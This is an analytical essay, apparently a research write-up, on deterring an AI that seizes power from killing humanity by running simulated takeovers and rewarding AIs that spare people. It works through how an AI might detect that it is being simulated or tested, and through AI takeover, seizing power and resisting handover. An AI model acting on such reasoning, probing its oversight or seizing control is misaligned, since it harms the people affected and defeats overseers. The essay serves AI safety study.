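Suppose simulators run s takeover histories for every real takeover, and an AI gives each of them the same weight. Before it considers any evidence, the odds that it is simulated are s to 1. Now let d be the share of simulations with a flaw that the AI would have noticed by the time it decides whether to spare humanity. An AI that has noticed nothing can rule those out, which leaves s(1 − d) simulations for every real takeover. The probability that it is in one of them is

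p = s(1 − d) / (1 + s(1 − d))

To restore p to its value with flawless simulations, the simulator has to run 1/(1 − d) times as many. That means twice as many if half the simulations are flawed, and a hundred times as many if 99 percent are.

In Matolcsi's example of one planet against ten, sparing humanity is the better choice when p is above 1/11. With one simulation for every real takeover, this holds as long as d is below 90 percent. With 100 simulations, it holds as long as d is below 99.9 percent. Most of the simulations can therefore be unconvincing, as long as the AI in base reality can't rule out being in one of the convincing ones.

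How much a hundredfold increase matters depends on how much computation one run takes. At the middle estimate for simulating everyone's minds, 100 one-year runs would take the planet-mass computer 25 billionths of a second. If each run also had to follow every atom in the active layers of the world's AI chips, 100 runs would take about six years. Improving each run is often better than doing more runs. Reducing d from 99 to 90 percent is worthwhile if each run then takes less than ten times as much computation.

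A simulation with simplified physics can fool the AI inside it and still fail as a deterrent, because an AI in base reality can check for the simplification. If the simulator left out neutrinos from space, for example, an AI in base reality could use data from one neutrino detector to rule out being in that simulation. Such runs count toward d, and the simulator may still owe compensation to AIs in them that spared humanity in good faith.

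### An AI with nothing to compare

Matolcsi thinks it very unlikely that convincing simulations will be too hard to make. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he finds it hard to imagine how a young AI could become confident that no universe-conquering superintelligence was simulating it. The AI can't be certain that its perceptions are accurate, let alone know the physics and computing power outside its world.

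An AI that has never seen base reality can't recognize a flaw just because it differs from base reality. It needs two pieces of evidence that conflict. Suppose a detector would click on exactly half of all trials in base reality, but the simulator's approximation makes it click on 50.01 percent. After about 600 million trials, the difference from one half would reach five standard deviations, the usual standard for a discovery in particle physics. But if every detector and textbook in the AI's world gave the same figure, the AI would have no reason to blame a simulator and would treat 50.01 percent as a fact about nature.

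The rules of the bargain give the AI another reason not to investigate. If it is in a simulation and the simulator catches it investigating before it binds itself, it forfeits the ten planets. If it is in base reality, investigating might save it one planet. The AI again compares 10p with 1 − p, where p is now the probability, before any investigation, that it is in a simulation. If sparing humanity is worthwhile given what the AI already knows, so is not investigating. The value of d therefore depends only on flaws that the AI notices before it commits, without searching for them.

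*Alignment by default*, a post on LessWrong, goes further, arguing that a rational AI would refuse to lower its estimate of being simulated, whatever it found. A simulator testing whether the AI will spare its creators can't trust an AI that would change its mind on seeing evidence that it is in the real world, because it will find such evidence if released. The simulator could also inspect the AI's calculations afterwards, so even thinking the question through might be risky for the AI. The post concludes that the simulation might not need to be very good, since the AI would probably commit to this refusal before looking at the simulation closely.

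The argument has to assume that the simulator is testing for mercy. Commenters pointed out that a simulated AI might instead be a candidate for a video game, or part of a larger AI's search for the best way to get rid of humanity. The post's author replied that none of these alternatives seems especially likely. The author also said that the first AI capable of a takeover would probably reason this way if it were something like a language model, but was unsure about other designs.

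To take over the world, an AI has to read archives, run factories and improve its instruments, and any of these may reveal a contradiction in the simulation even if the AI isn't looking for one. The simulator would also need a way to tell deliberate tests of the simulation from ordinary research, since the same experiment might serve either purpose.

### Altering the AI's senses or reasoning

If the AI finds a contradiction, the simulator can change the instrument reading that revealed it or change what the AI concludes. Bostrom suggested editing the memories of people who noticed a mistake, and *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, another LessWrong post, suggests editing the inhabitants' beliefs about whether their world is consistent.

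Tampering with the minds of simulated AIs could affect an AI in base reality whose mind nobody has touched. Suppose that AI checks its world carefully and finds no flaws. If simulators have made many simulated AIs equally convinced that their worlds are flawless, its conviction is no evidence that it is in base reality. Matolcsi applies the same idea to an AI's estimate of humans' chances of aligning a superintelligence. An AI might calculate that humans had almost no chance, and infer that no human civilization exists to simulate it. He proposes interfering with some simulated AIs so that they falsely reach that conclusion. An AI that reaches it without interference then can't rely on it. However, he isn't sure that tampering with a simulated mind in this way is morally permissible.

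Such monitoring looks computationally manageable. If the simulator spent 1,000 operations examining each operation of an AI that performs 10^22 per second, a year of monitoring would take about 3 × 10^32 operations, roughly as many as simulating 8 billion people at the middle estimate.

The greater problem is that tampering weakens the bargain. In a comment under Matolcsi's post, Soares wrote that intercepting an AI's internal checks on a large scale "puts significant strain on the trade possibilities". He did not explain why, but there are at least two difficulties. An altered mind may not choose as a real AI would, and an AI with reason to distrust its own calculations also has reason to distrust the ones that favour sparing humanity. A simulator can reduce both problems by altering only the AI's conclusions about whether the world is real, but those are closely tied to its beliefs about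 physics, history and the reward itself.

Soares added that heavy interference is close to a threat, and he thinks a sensible AI ignores threats. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected in the same discussion to any plan that relies on fooling new superintelligences. He thought they would be very hard to fool, and that fully grown ones would probably retaliate. Matolcsi answered that he was offering deals that benefit the AI, which he wouldn't call fooling it.

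The simulator's moral limits can also reveal which worlds are real. Matolcsi, for example, would refuse to simulate an AI that is constantly miserable and can never become glad that it exists. If such an AI existed in base reality, it could infer that no decent human civilization was simulating it, and might feel free to kill everyone. For such AIs, d is 100 percent, and no number of other simulations would help. Matolcsi accepts this gap because he considers the moral rule more important. But he allows the simulator to create AIs that may be conscious, since otherwise any conscious AI would know it was in base reality.

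### Small inconsistencies over many observations

Even a very low error rate can expose a simulation if the AI makes enough observations. Suppose each observation independently has a one-in-a-million chance of revealing a contradiction that the AI would recognize. The probability that the AI has found no contradiction after n observations is then (1 − 10^-6)^n, or about e^(−n/1,000,000).

| Observations before the AI commits | Share of simulations exposed (d) | Runs needed, compared with flawless simulations |
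|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.5 percent | 1.1 times |
| 1 million | 63 percent | 2.7 times |
| 4.6 million | 99 percent | 100 times |
| 10 million | 99.995 percent | 22,000 times |
| 100 million | All but 1 in 2.7 × 10^43 | 2.7 × 10^43 times |

In the last row, extra runs are no longer a remedy, because they would take the planet-mass computer about 2 × 10^26 years even at the middle estimate for simulating minds. Lowering the error rate to one in 100 million would bring the multiplier back to 2.7. The simulator therefore has to keep errors to about one in n or fewer. That is demanding if the AI reads a million sensors once a second, since it would make about 3 × 10^13 observations in a year.

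The example probably exaggerates the danger, because most sensor readings have no chance of contradicting anything. A camera image of an empty corridor is consistent with nearly every possible history of that corridor. So n should count only comparisons between records that ought to agree. Errors also often share a cause, so a simulator that fixes one faulty approximation may remove millions of contradictions. But one that it misses could expose every run that uses it.

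An AI also has to distinguish flaws in the simulation from ordinary mistakes, which are common in base reality. In 2011 the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation* (Beane, Davoudi and Savage, 2012) notes that other physicists had considered whether a grid underlying space could explain the result. The experimenters later traced it to faulty equipment, including a loose cable. The paper also mentions, without claiming the idea is testable, that the small energy of empty space might be a rounding error in a simulator's program.

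Because of misleading signs like these, an AI that sees no flaws has weaker evidence that it is in base reality. If f is the probability that an AI in base reality would mistake something for a flaw, the multiplier becomes (1 − f)/(1 − d). With d at 99 percent and f at 50 percent, the simulator needs 50 times as many runs instead of 100.

The simulator can also repair a run instead of replacing it. If the AI notices a contradiction that arose during the run, the simulator can return to the previous day's saved state, correct the error and continue. In the example, a 99 percent chance of exposure corresponds to an average of 4.6 contradictions per run. Recomputing one day for each adds a little over 1 percent to the computation for a one-year run, whereas running more simulations increases it a hundredfold. Repair works only if the error is recent. If two ancient records disagree, the error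 may be centuries old, in a past that many runs share.

### The entropy argument

A simulated world might contain no contradictions and still differ in kind from a real one. Soares argued in 2024 that a simulator's guesses about how history might go would have much more entropy than the histories physics produces. Entropy here measures how widely a set of probabilities is spread, and each added bit doubles the number of equally likely possibilities. Soares compared real histories to thin, wiggly curves drawn all over a disk, where it is much harder to pick a point that lies on a curve than to pick a random point on the disk, which is easy.

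Soares supposed that a civilization might use up to a star's resources to narrow down its guesses. He thought it might still have more than 50 bits of excess entropy, and could easily have 1,000. With N excess bits, only about one in 2^N simulated histories would be one that physics produces.

This is a very severe case of the problem in terms of d. If an AI could recognize which histories physics produces, it would know that all but one in 2^N of the simulations were wrong, and the simulator would need 2^N times as many runs. For 50 bits, the multiplier is about 10^15. At the middle estimate for simulating minds, the planet-mass computer could complete that many runs in just over three days for each run originally planned. For 1,000 bits, the multiplier is about 10^301, which is more than any civilization could carry out.

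The argument depends on the AI being able to recognize a real history. As Matolcsi replied, a young AI can't do that any better than the simulator can. Every accidental fact about its world, such as the shape of a coastline or the name of a king, is equally surprising to it whether the world is real or simulated, so learning the fact reduces the probability of both possibilities by the same factor and the odds remain s to 1.

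Soares withdrew the objection, accepting that the simulator's guesses need not have more entropy than physics in any sense that matters. He wrote that even if they do, an AI should take the deal when the simulations are compelling, as long as it can't predict any difference between the values of simulated AIs and real ones. If simulated AIs nearly always wanted paperclips and real ones rarely did, an AI that wanted something else would have good evidence that it was real.

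The commenter dxu was not convinced and asked what an ideal reasoner, a Solomonoff inductor, would conclude. Such a reasoner considers every computer program that could have produced its observations and gives more weight to shorter ones. It has unlimited computing power, so it could tell a perfect simulation from a very good one. If no simulator had produced exactly its surroundings, it would correctly conclude that it was in base reality. But dxu acknowledged that reasoners with limited computing power can't do this, and wasn't certain how far the argument applies to them.

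Soares replied that in practice the entropy argument still suggests it is "actually pretty hard to fool a superintelligence", even for another superintelligence, unless the simulator interferes heavily with the young superintelligence's checks. He added that the simulator's bargaining power drops dramatically if it can't fool the young superintelligence. He didn't think this settled the wider question, because a simulator could still watch real alien societies.

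The two positions are closer than they seem, because they concern AIs of different ability. Many minds more capable than the young AI but less capable than the ideal reasoner could check some of the statistics of their world. Such a mind might, for instance, calculate how often certain mutations should occur together in a genome, or how often wars should follow bad harvests, and compare the results with its records. The more computing power it has, the more such patterns it can test, and the larger d becomes. This gives the simulator a reason to stop the run early, in addition to the AI's growing need for computation.

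### Traces of a grid in cosmic rays

Beane and colleagues looked for a specific, testable flaw in a simulated universe. Physicists already simulate the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together, by representing space and time as a grid of points. Their grids are a few millionths of a billionth of a metre across. Beane and colleagues asked what we would observe if our whole universe were simulated on a cubic grid of this type with the simplest of today's methods.

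One consequence is that a particle's behavior would depend on its direction of travel. On a cubic grid, moving along a row of points differs slightly from moving diagonally, whereas in ordinary physics all directions are equivalent. The difference is tiny for a particle whose wavelength is much longer than the grid spacing, and it grows as the particle's energy rises. The grid also sets a maximum energy, which is higher when the spacing is smaller.

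Cosmic rays are the most energetic particles we can observe. Protons above a certain energy collide with the faint radiation left over from the big bang and lose energy. This produces a limit called the GZK cutoff, which *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of other civilizations, puts at about 5 × 10^19 electronvolts. (Beane and colleagues give a figure about ten times higher, but only as an order-of-magnitude estimate.) Observations show the number of cosmic rays falling off at roughly the expected energy. A coarser grid would have cut them off at a lower energy, so the spacing can be at most about 10^-27 metres. That is about 10,000 times finer than the grid Vazza used for his low-resolution Earth, but tens of millions of times coarser than the one he used for full detail.

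If the spacing were close to this limit, the most energetic cosmic rays would show a pattern across the sky with the symmetry of a cube. This pattern would not be conclusive, because a background field with a preferred direction could also cause differences between directions, as Beane and colleagues note. If the spacing were much smaller, the radiation would keep the cosmic rays from reaching energies high enough to reveal the grid.

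Beane and colleagues also derived limits from precise laboratory measurements of the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, and of the strength of the electromagnetic force. These limits are about 3,000 and 250 times weaker, respectively, than the limit from cosmic rays. They depend on the simulator using the simplest method, and a common refinement would make them much weaker still. Beane and colleagues think all but the earliest simulations of a universe would probably include such improvements.

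A null result therefore rules out uniform cubic grids coarser than about 10^-27 metres but is little evidence about other designs. It doesn't count against a simulator that computes detail on demand, because such a simulator can generate readings with no preferred direction for a cosmic-ray observatory and never compute a grid. If 1 percent of simulators used coarse uniform grids, finding no trace of a grid would mean d = 1 percent, and the other simulators would need only about 1 percent more runs to compensate.

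The paper shows why a simulator would avoid hiding a grid by making it finer. In the simulations of the strong force that it examined, the computation needed rises with the sixth power of the grid's fineness, so a grid ten times finer takes a million times as much computation. An AI would need far fewer resources to probe higher energies than the simulator would need to refine the whole grid. Beane and colleagues remark that a simulator with finite resources must use a finite spacing, so in principle its creations could always discover it. A young AI would have limited opportunity to do so, because cosmic rays above 10^20 electronvolts strike each square kilometre about once a century, and building a giant array to collect them would look very much like the testing that Matolcsi's rules forbid.

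### Test recognition by current models

Today's language models can often tell a test from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one example of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for human judges and 50 percent for guessing.

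Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but a higher score would still be weak evidence that an AI could detect a simulated takeover history. The human result suggests that many of the tests contained clues an attentive person could spot, and most were written to measure ability, not to look real. The models could also compare the tests with the vast amount of text from real situations they had learned from, while an AI raised inside a simulation would have only the simulation's own records. People today only partly understand the reasoning of the models they are trying to deceive, but the simulator could read the AI's thoughts, find out what had made it suspicious, and correct the next run.

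## How many simulations are needed, and whether prediction could replace them

A simulator that can easily run one takeover history may not have the resources to run a billion trillion of them. The usual way to work out how many simulations are needed is to assume that an AI considers itself equally likely to be any of the AIs, real or simulated, that face the same choice.

### The count

Let w be the share of civilizations that succeed in aligning their AI. Each of these runs N takeover histories, and each of the others suffers one real takeover. For every civilization there are then, on average, wN simulated takeovers and 1 − w real ones. If p is again the AI's probability of being in a simulation,

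p = wN / (wN + 1 − w)

Matolcsi gives a simple case in the comments under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. If half of all civilizations succeed and each of those runs two simulations, p is two thirds. If a share w of civilizations succeed, each of those must run 9(1 − w)/w simulations to raise p to 90 percent. The last column of the table below uses the middle estimate for simulating everyone's minds for one year.

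| Share of civilizations that succeed (w) | Runs for p = 50 percent | Runs for p = 90 percent | Time on the planet-mass computer for p = 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1 | 9 | 2.3 billionths of a second |
| 10 percent | 9 | 81 | 20 billionths of a second |
| One in a million | 10^6 | 9 × 10^6 | 2.3 thousandths of a second |
| One in a billion | 10^9 | 9 × 10^9 | 2.3 seconds |
| 2^-75 | 3.8 × 10^22 | 3.4 × 10^23 | 2.7 million years |

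If each run also simulated every atom in the active layers of the world's AI chips, the 81 runs in the second row would take about five years, and the 9 × 10^9 runs in the fourth would take about 500 million years. More runs would be needed if the AI noticed flaws in some of them, or if rival simulators rewarded AIs for ignoring humanity.

The count also depends on whether successful civilizations would actually run the simulations. Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory, commented that he saw nothing people could do today that would bind their successors. The commenter avturchin replied that a young AI wouldn't know whether those successors would follow through either, and would put the chance at one half. If only a share f of successful civilizations run the simulations, each must run 1/f times as many to keep p the same. At w = 10 percent, each participating civilization needs 162 runs if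 half take part and 8,100 if one in a hundred does.

The simulator can choose N after it has succeeded, when its superintelligent advisers can estimate how likely success was. Matolcsi proposes that it run more simulations if success was unlikely. An AI that expects simulators to do this doesn't need to know w to estimate p. If every successful civilization runs 9(1 − w)/w histories, p is 90 percent whether alignment is easy or hard, as long as the simulators have the resources to run them.

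### How small the share could be

The figure of 2^-75 comes from Soares, who relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. In this view, each possible outcome of a quantum event happens in its own branch of reality, and the branch's weight corresponds to the outcome's probability. Soares pointed out that giving humanity a 20 percent chance of success doesn't mean believing it succeeds in 20 percent of the branches that start from today, because the outcome may already be settled in nearly all of them without people knowing which way. If success would take 75 quantum coin flips that all land the right way, humanity succeeds in only 2^-75 of the branches, or about one in 4 × 10^22.

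He chose 75 because at that number the survivors could hardly buy the losers one star, even with their whole universe. He later explained that the number was a threshold, not an estimate of humanity's chances, though his best guess was that changing the outcome starting from today would take more than 75 flips.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that the true share must be far larger. Suppose the risk of takeover would be one in 10 billion higher if Soares had never been born. His birth depended on roughly one quantum coin flip about 35 years earlier, so a single flip can change the risk by that much. Over ten years, a few flips might still spare somebody an illness and give them an extra week of work, which Greenblatt valued at a one in 10 trillion reduction in risk. He admitted the argument was messy, because it averages over worlds in which such work helps a great deal and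 worlds in which it does nothing. Even a share of one in 10 trillion would bring the count for p = 90 percent down to 9 × 10^13 runs, which would take the planet-mass computer about six hours.

Soares agreed that 75 flips would probably be enough if they began 50 years ago, since they could change which people were born. Matolcsi thinks the starting point should be even earlier, because a civilization that diverged 200 years ago could have made the same proposal as one that split off today. Going back further also includes more civilizations that fail, and Soares doubted that distant survivors would have enough to spare for all of them. But the head count depends only on the ratio of successes to failures.

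### Whether every history weighs the same

Counting real and simulated takeovers may not be a valid way to compare them if the universe is infinite, as Matolcsi acknowledges in his post. There could then be infinitely many of each, and they could be paired one to one even if every successful civilization ran 81 histories, so the totals alone don't determine a ratio. People who work on the problem therefore try to give each situation a weight, called its measure, but they have not agreed on how to assign it.

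One candidate is the rule that a Solomonoff inductor follows, which favours shorter programs. The commenter dxu argued that this rule favours base reality. A program that reproduces a real AI's observations has to specify the laws of physics and a branch, while one that reproduces a simulated AI's observations also has to locate a simulation inside that branch. Each additional bit halves a program's weight, so if locating the simulation took ten more bits, the number of runs needed would rise from 81 to about 83,000.

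Matolcsi replied that the two descriptions should be about equally long. One has to pick out the Earth and a moment in its history, and the other has to pick out a planet with a server on it and a moment in the simulation. Neither of them calculated the lengths. A difference of ten or twenty bits would hardly matter if each run takes little compute, but a difference of 75 bits would multiply the number of simulations needed by about 4 × 10^22.

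### A hundred bits of possible AIs

The commenter who thought 100 bits of variety would require 2^100 runs also considered what would happen if humanity spent the whole universe on 10^29 runs at ten planets each. With the comment's figure of 10^33 candidates, an AI would put its chance of being simulated at one in 10,000. It would expect only a thousandth of a planet for sparing humanity, so it would take the Earth instead.

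With the corrected figure of about 1.3 × 10^30 candidates, the 10^29 runs would cover nearly 8 percent. By the comment's method, the AI would expect to gain about 0.8 of a planet, almost as much as it gives up.

The larger mistake is to assume that the simulator has to cover every candidate. An AI's goals are like any other accidental fact about its world: if they are just as unlikely in a simulation as in reality, learning them leaves the odds unchanged. More generally, if a fraction q of real takeovers produce an AI of a given kind, and a fraction r of simulated ones do, the odds that such an AI is simulated are

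wNr to (1 − w)q

When the simulator draws its AIs at random from the same range as real ones, r equals q and both drop out of the calculation. The variety of possible AIs then doesn't affect how many simulations are needed, even if q is 2^-100. This reasoning uses only ordinary probability and also holds if there is a single world.

Matolcsi's reply to the comment did use many worlds, because he was defending a different version of the proposal, based on acausal trade. In acausal trade, two parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because each can work out what the other will do. A successful civilization would spend resources on the goals of an AI that took over in another branch, and that AI would spare its humans in return. Matolcsi suggested that humans in each successful branch spin "a big quantum wheel" and trade with whichever AI comes up. An AI that wins in 2^-100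 of the lost branches then finds a partner in 2^-100 of the successful ones, and no civilization has to trade with every AI.

If there is only one world, an AI that takes over in reality almost certainly has no such partner. Matolcsi thinks that anyone who rejects many worlds should give up the trade version and rely on the AI's uncertainty about whether it is in a simulation. Another commenter thought the trade could still work if the AI follows the policy it would have chosen before learning which world was real.

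Sampling requires the simulator to get the mixture of AIs roughly right. Soares objected that humanity's survivors would have trouble working out what had killed people in other branches, since one AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi answered that they could simulate how such AIs come to exist and see what they want. Modest errors in the mixture require a manageable number of extra runs. A kind of AI that turns up half as often in simulations as in reality needs twice as many runs, but one that turns up a thousandth as often needs a thousand times as many. The extra runs are needed only if the AI can tell that its kind is under-represented, which a young AI would find hard.

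### Why the count might do no work

Some critics think that the number of runs is irrelevant and only the total payment matters. Take an AI that values resources in proportion to their amount. Let T be the total that each successful civilization pays, divided equally among its N runs, and let C be what it costs a real AI to spare humanity. If AIs of this kind spare humanity, they gain T/N in each of N runs in a share w of civilizations, and lose C in the rest. The bargain is worthwhile when

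w × N × (T/N) > (1 − w) × C

and since N cancels, this is the same as

wT > (1 − w)C

If C is one planet and w is 10 percent, the total payment has to exceed nine planets, whether it goes to one simulated AI or is split among a million. A head-counting AI compares pT/N with (1 − p)C, and substituting the formula for p gives the same condition.

The earlier rule that p must be above 1/11 with ten planets per run is a special case. The number of runs seemed to matter there because each additional run added ten planets to the total.

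In an extreme example from Soares, humanity survives in one branch in a billion and simulates the AI a trillion times there, hoping to convince it that the odds of being simulated are 1,000 to 1. An AI that cares how much of reality it can fill with what it likes would ignore those odds and compare what it could take in nearly all branches with what humanity could give it in a billionth of them. Soares at first thought humanity was asking for the whole universe. He withdrew that part of his criticism when Greenblatt pointed out that it was asking for one planet, but he still held that the number of simulations makes no difference.

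They then agreed on roughly the condition above. In Soares's version, humanity survives in 1/X of reality and offers 1/Y of its universe, and the offer is worth accepting if 1/(XY) of a universe is more than the AI would give up by preserving humanity. Greenblatt supposed that evolved life of any kind controls 1 percent of reality and would use a millionth of its resources to save others from such AIs. That makes the offer worth one 100-millionth of a universe.

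Other commenters on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* agreed. Bushnaq compared the situation to a fight over a pie that Alice is almost certain to win. She may settle by giving Bob a small slice in proportion to his chance of winning, but Bob can't enlarge the slice by promising to simulate her many times. Habryka called the idea of simulating the AI millions of times "mostly a distraction" from the trade.

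Matolcsi accepts this for an AI that maximizes expected resources, but he doubts that the first AI to take over will necessarily be one. He notes that humans mostly don't reason this way, and that an AI might be swayed by the fact alone that most minds in its position are simulated. He would therefore divide ten million planets among a million simulations.

If the runs take little computation, the simulator can split the reward across a million of them as insurance without using many more resources. At the middle estimate for simulating minds, the other 999,999 runs would take the planet-mass computer 0.25 milliseconds. If each run also tracked the atoms in the AI chips, the extra runs would occupy 60,000 such computers for a year. That is still much less than the reward, which would permanently use up ten million planets. But if each run had to track every atom on Earth, a million runs would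 use the mass energy of about 450 million Suns, by the earlier estimate, which would give the simulator a strong reason to run one history instead of a million.

### AIs that would respond to the count

For some goals, larger rewards can't replace more simulations. An AI that cares only about its own survival gains nothing from a second planet, so giving one simulated AI ten million planets is wasteful. Matolcsi wants such an AI to do more than spare humanity. It should also build a successor that shares human aims but guarantees the old AI's safety, and hand power to that successor. A simulated AI that did this would be certain to survive, while one that only spared humanity would have a 50 percent chance and one that harmed people needlessly would have at most 25 percent.

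Suppose an AI in base reality is certain to survive if it keeps power and has a 99 percent chance if it hands power over. Handing over raises its chance of survival by 50 percentage points in a simulation and lowers it by one point in reality. If p is the probability that it is in a simulation, it should hand over when 50p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above about 2 percent. At w = 10 percent, one run per successful civilization is enough. At w = one in a billion, each successful civilization needs about 20 million runs, and increasing the reward per run would not reduce that number.

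Soares also objects to targeting AIs that count instances of themselves. If an AI's welfare depends on what happens to its copies, he considers it a threat to promise to create copies and treat them according to the AI's choice. The AI would be better off if nobody had made the promise, and nobody would make it to an AI known to ignore such promises. Matolcsi denies that his offers are threats, because he would ensure that every simulated AI is glad to have existed. This defence is more convincing when the AI is offered ten extra planets than when it faces a 75 percent risk of shutdown.

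Such an AI would also respond to offers from anyone else with enough computers. *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?*, a 2026 post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, examines whether someone far away could influence reward-seeking AIs by committing to run many copies of them in simulated deployments with different incentives. According to the post, such influence would probably be bad for developers on balance, because they have fairly tight control over the rewards in training and deployment but can't stop distant actors from making competing offers.

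The post is relevant to how many simulations are needed because reward-seekers are a plausible kind of AI for which the number of simulated copies might matter. It doesn't show that real systems respond to that number. If they do, humanity's simulations would be one of several offers. Matolcsi conceded in the comments that his plan to obtain a full handover of power would probably fail for this reason.

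### Predicting the AI's choice

If only the total resources given to the AI's goals matter, the simulator may not need to run any takeover histories. Greenblatt argued that an accurate prediction of what the AI would do is enough, provided the AI has a suitable decision theory and its goals benefit in proportion to the resources they receive. The successful civilization works out which AIs might have taken over and whether each would have spared humanity, then devotes planets to the goals of those that would have. An AI in base reality knows that its goals gain resources elsewhere only if it is the sort of AI that spares people. It doesn't have to believe that its world might be simulated, so flaws in simulations don't matter, and no conscious being has to live through a simulated takeover.

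The prediction doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose that it is right with probability a, whichever choice the AI makes. An AI that spares humanity is paid with probability a, and one that doesn't is paid by mistake with probability 1 − a. The condition becomes

(2a − 1)wT > (1 − w)C

The total payment has to be about 2 percent larger than with perfect prediction if the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, twice as large at 75 percent, and ten times as large at 55 percent. At 50 percent the predictor is only guessing, and no payment will work.

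An AI that follows causal decision theory, which judges an act only by what it causes, would ignore the prediction, because nothing the AI does can affect a prediction made in another branch. It could still respond to the possibility of being in a simulation, because if it is in one, its conduct causes the reward. Matolcsi thinks there is a decent chance that the first AI to take over will reason causally, and says such reasoning is very common among humans. Habryka disagreed, citing the way people naturally respond to threats.

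Prediction could save a great deal of computation. Running an AI at 10^22 operations per second for an hour takes 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is about one seven-millionth of the middle estimate for simulating everyone's minds for a year, and about 10^47 times fewer operations than following every atom on Earth for a year. Predicting a yes-or-no answer might take even less computation if the AI's code makes its choice easy to work out. If there is no shortcut, the predictor has to run the part of the AI's reasoning that leads to the decision, along with any experiences that would influence it.

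Matolcsi thought there was about a 50% chance that finding out what AIs want, and which of them spare people, would require some kind of simulation anyway. He was also unsure whether anyone could predict such a complex mind without creating a mind that has experiences. If prediction did create one, the AI inside the prediction could wonder whether it was real, and the prediction would be a simulated takeover with most of the surrounding world left out. But he expected either method to use few resources compared with the payments.

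A follow-up to Greenblatt's comment raised a timing problem. The AI gives up most during and just after the takeover, when it may not yet be able to predict what distant civilizations would do. If its early choices don't depend on whether those civilizations would reward them, the civilizations have no reason to do so, and the trade fails just when people are in most danger. A clear public commitment from humanity might help, since the AI could read it rather than deduce it. Simulating takeovers reduces how much the AI needs to predict at this early stage, because it only has to suspect that it may be in a simulation.

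## The total cost compared with the resources of the reachable universe

Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so many of the galaxies we can see are too distant for anything leaving Earth today, even light, to ever reach them. This limits the resources a simulator could use.

### The budget

Ord (2021) calculated in *The Edges of Our Universe* that, under the standard model of cosmology, we can still affect galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away. That region contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 percent of those we can observe, and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. *A Map of the Universe* gives a figure near the low end, about 2 × 10^21 stars. These figures may not apply if the universe's expansion doesn't keep accelerating as the standard model predicts.

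Ord puts the total energy of the reachable universe at about 10^70 joules, counting mass as energy, but a civilization might be able to use only a little of it. About 69 percent is dark energy, the unknown form of energy that accelerates the universe's expansion. Dark matter and the extremely thin gas between galaxies make up 98 percent of the matter.

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, estimated that a civilization travelling at 99 percent of the speed of light could reach stars with a combined mass of about 9 × 10^19 Suns, and planets and other solid bodies with a combined mass of about 4.5 × 10^22 Earths. At half the speed of light, both figures are 36 times smaller.

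Ord estimates that a civilization using all the starlight in the region would have 4 × 10^46 watts, or 10^20 times the output of the Sun. The region's resources are therefore equivalent to roughly 10^20 Suns, whether measured by mass or by light.

### The energy needed to erase a bit

Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy that a computer must turn into heat when it erases one bit of information:

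E = kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature in degrees above absolute zero, and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.4 × 10^-23 joules per degree. At room temperature, where T is about 300, erasing one bit takes at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. The Sun gives off 4 × 10^26 watts, enough for about 1.4 × 10^47 erasures per second.

At 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the present temperature of the radiation left over from the big bang, the same light would be enough for about 100 times as many. However, cold objects shed heat slowly. A sphere radiating the Sun's whole output would need a radius of less than twice the Earth's distance from the Sun at room temperature, but more than a quarter of a light year at 3 degrees. Room temperature is therefore the more cautious assumption.

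A single FLOP on ordinary hardware erases many bits. If we allow 100 bits per FLOP, one star could power 1.4 × 10^45 FLOP per second. Simulating everyone's minds for one year takes 2.5 × 10^32 FLOP at the middle estimate, so the star could power more than five trillion such simulations every second.

A reversible computer could do better, because the limit applies only to erasing bits. Sandberg and colleagues describe how it can keep all its intermediate results, copy out the answer and then retrace its steps to clear its memory without erasing anything. It still has to erase bits to correct errors and create blank memory, so it can't avoid the limit entirely.

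### The ledger

Let w again be the share of civilizations that succeed in aligning their AI. Each successful civilization must run 9(1 − w)/w takeover histories for an AI to think it 90 percent likely that it is in a simulation. To make sparing humanity worthwhile for the AI, the rewards each successful civilization gives must total more than (1 − w)C/w, where C is what a real AI gives up by sparing humanity.

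If the AI leaves people alive, it might lose only the use of one planet. But if sparing them slows its expansion into space, some galaxies will move out of reach. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi cites Ord's figure that a year's delay loses one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe. The table gives the energy needed to run the simulations, expressed as the time one star like the Sun would have to power them, using the assumptions above.

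| Share that succeed (w) | Runs | Running cost, minds only | Minimum payment if the AI loses a planet | Minimum payment if the AI loses a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 81 | 15 trillionths of a second of one star's output | 9 planets | 1.8 billionths of the reachable universe |
| One in a billion | 9 × 10^9 | 1.6 thousandths of a second | 1 billion planets | A fifth of the reachable universe |
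| 2^-75 | 3.4 × 10^23 | 1,900 years | 3.8 × 10^22 planets | 7.6 trillion reachable universes |

One planet-mass computer would need 2.7 million years for the runs in the last row. But the runs are independent, so 2.7 million such computers could finish them in a year.

More efficient chips aren't essential either. In January 2026, the world's AI chips used about 10 gigawatts to perform 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP per second, which is over two million times the energy per FLOP assumed in the table. At that efficiency, the runs in the last row would take the output of about 4.5 billion stars for a year, still less than a ten-billionth of the light from the stars in the reachable universe.

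The payment in the last row is a much greater problem. Even if the AI loses only one planet, the survivors would have to hand over about 84 percent of all the planetary matter they could reach by traveling at nearly the speed of light. If the AI loses a year, they couldn't make the payment.

### When the simulations cost more than the payments

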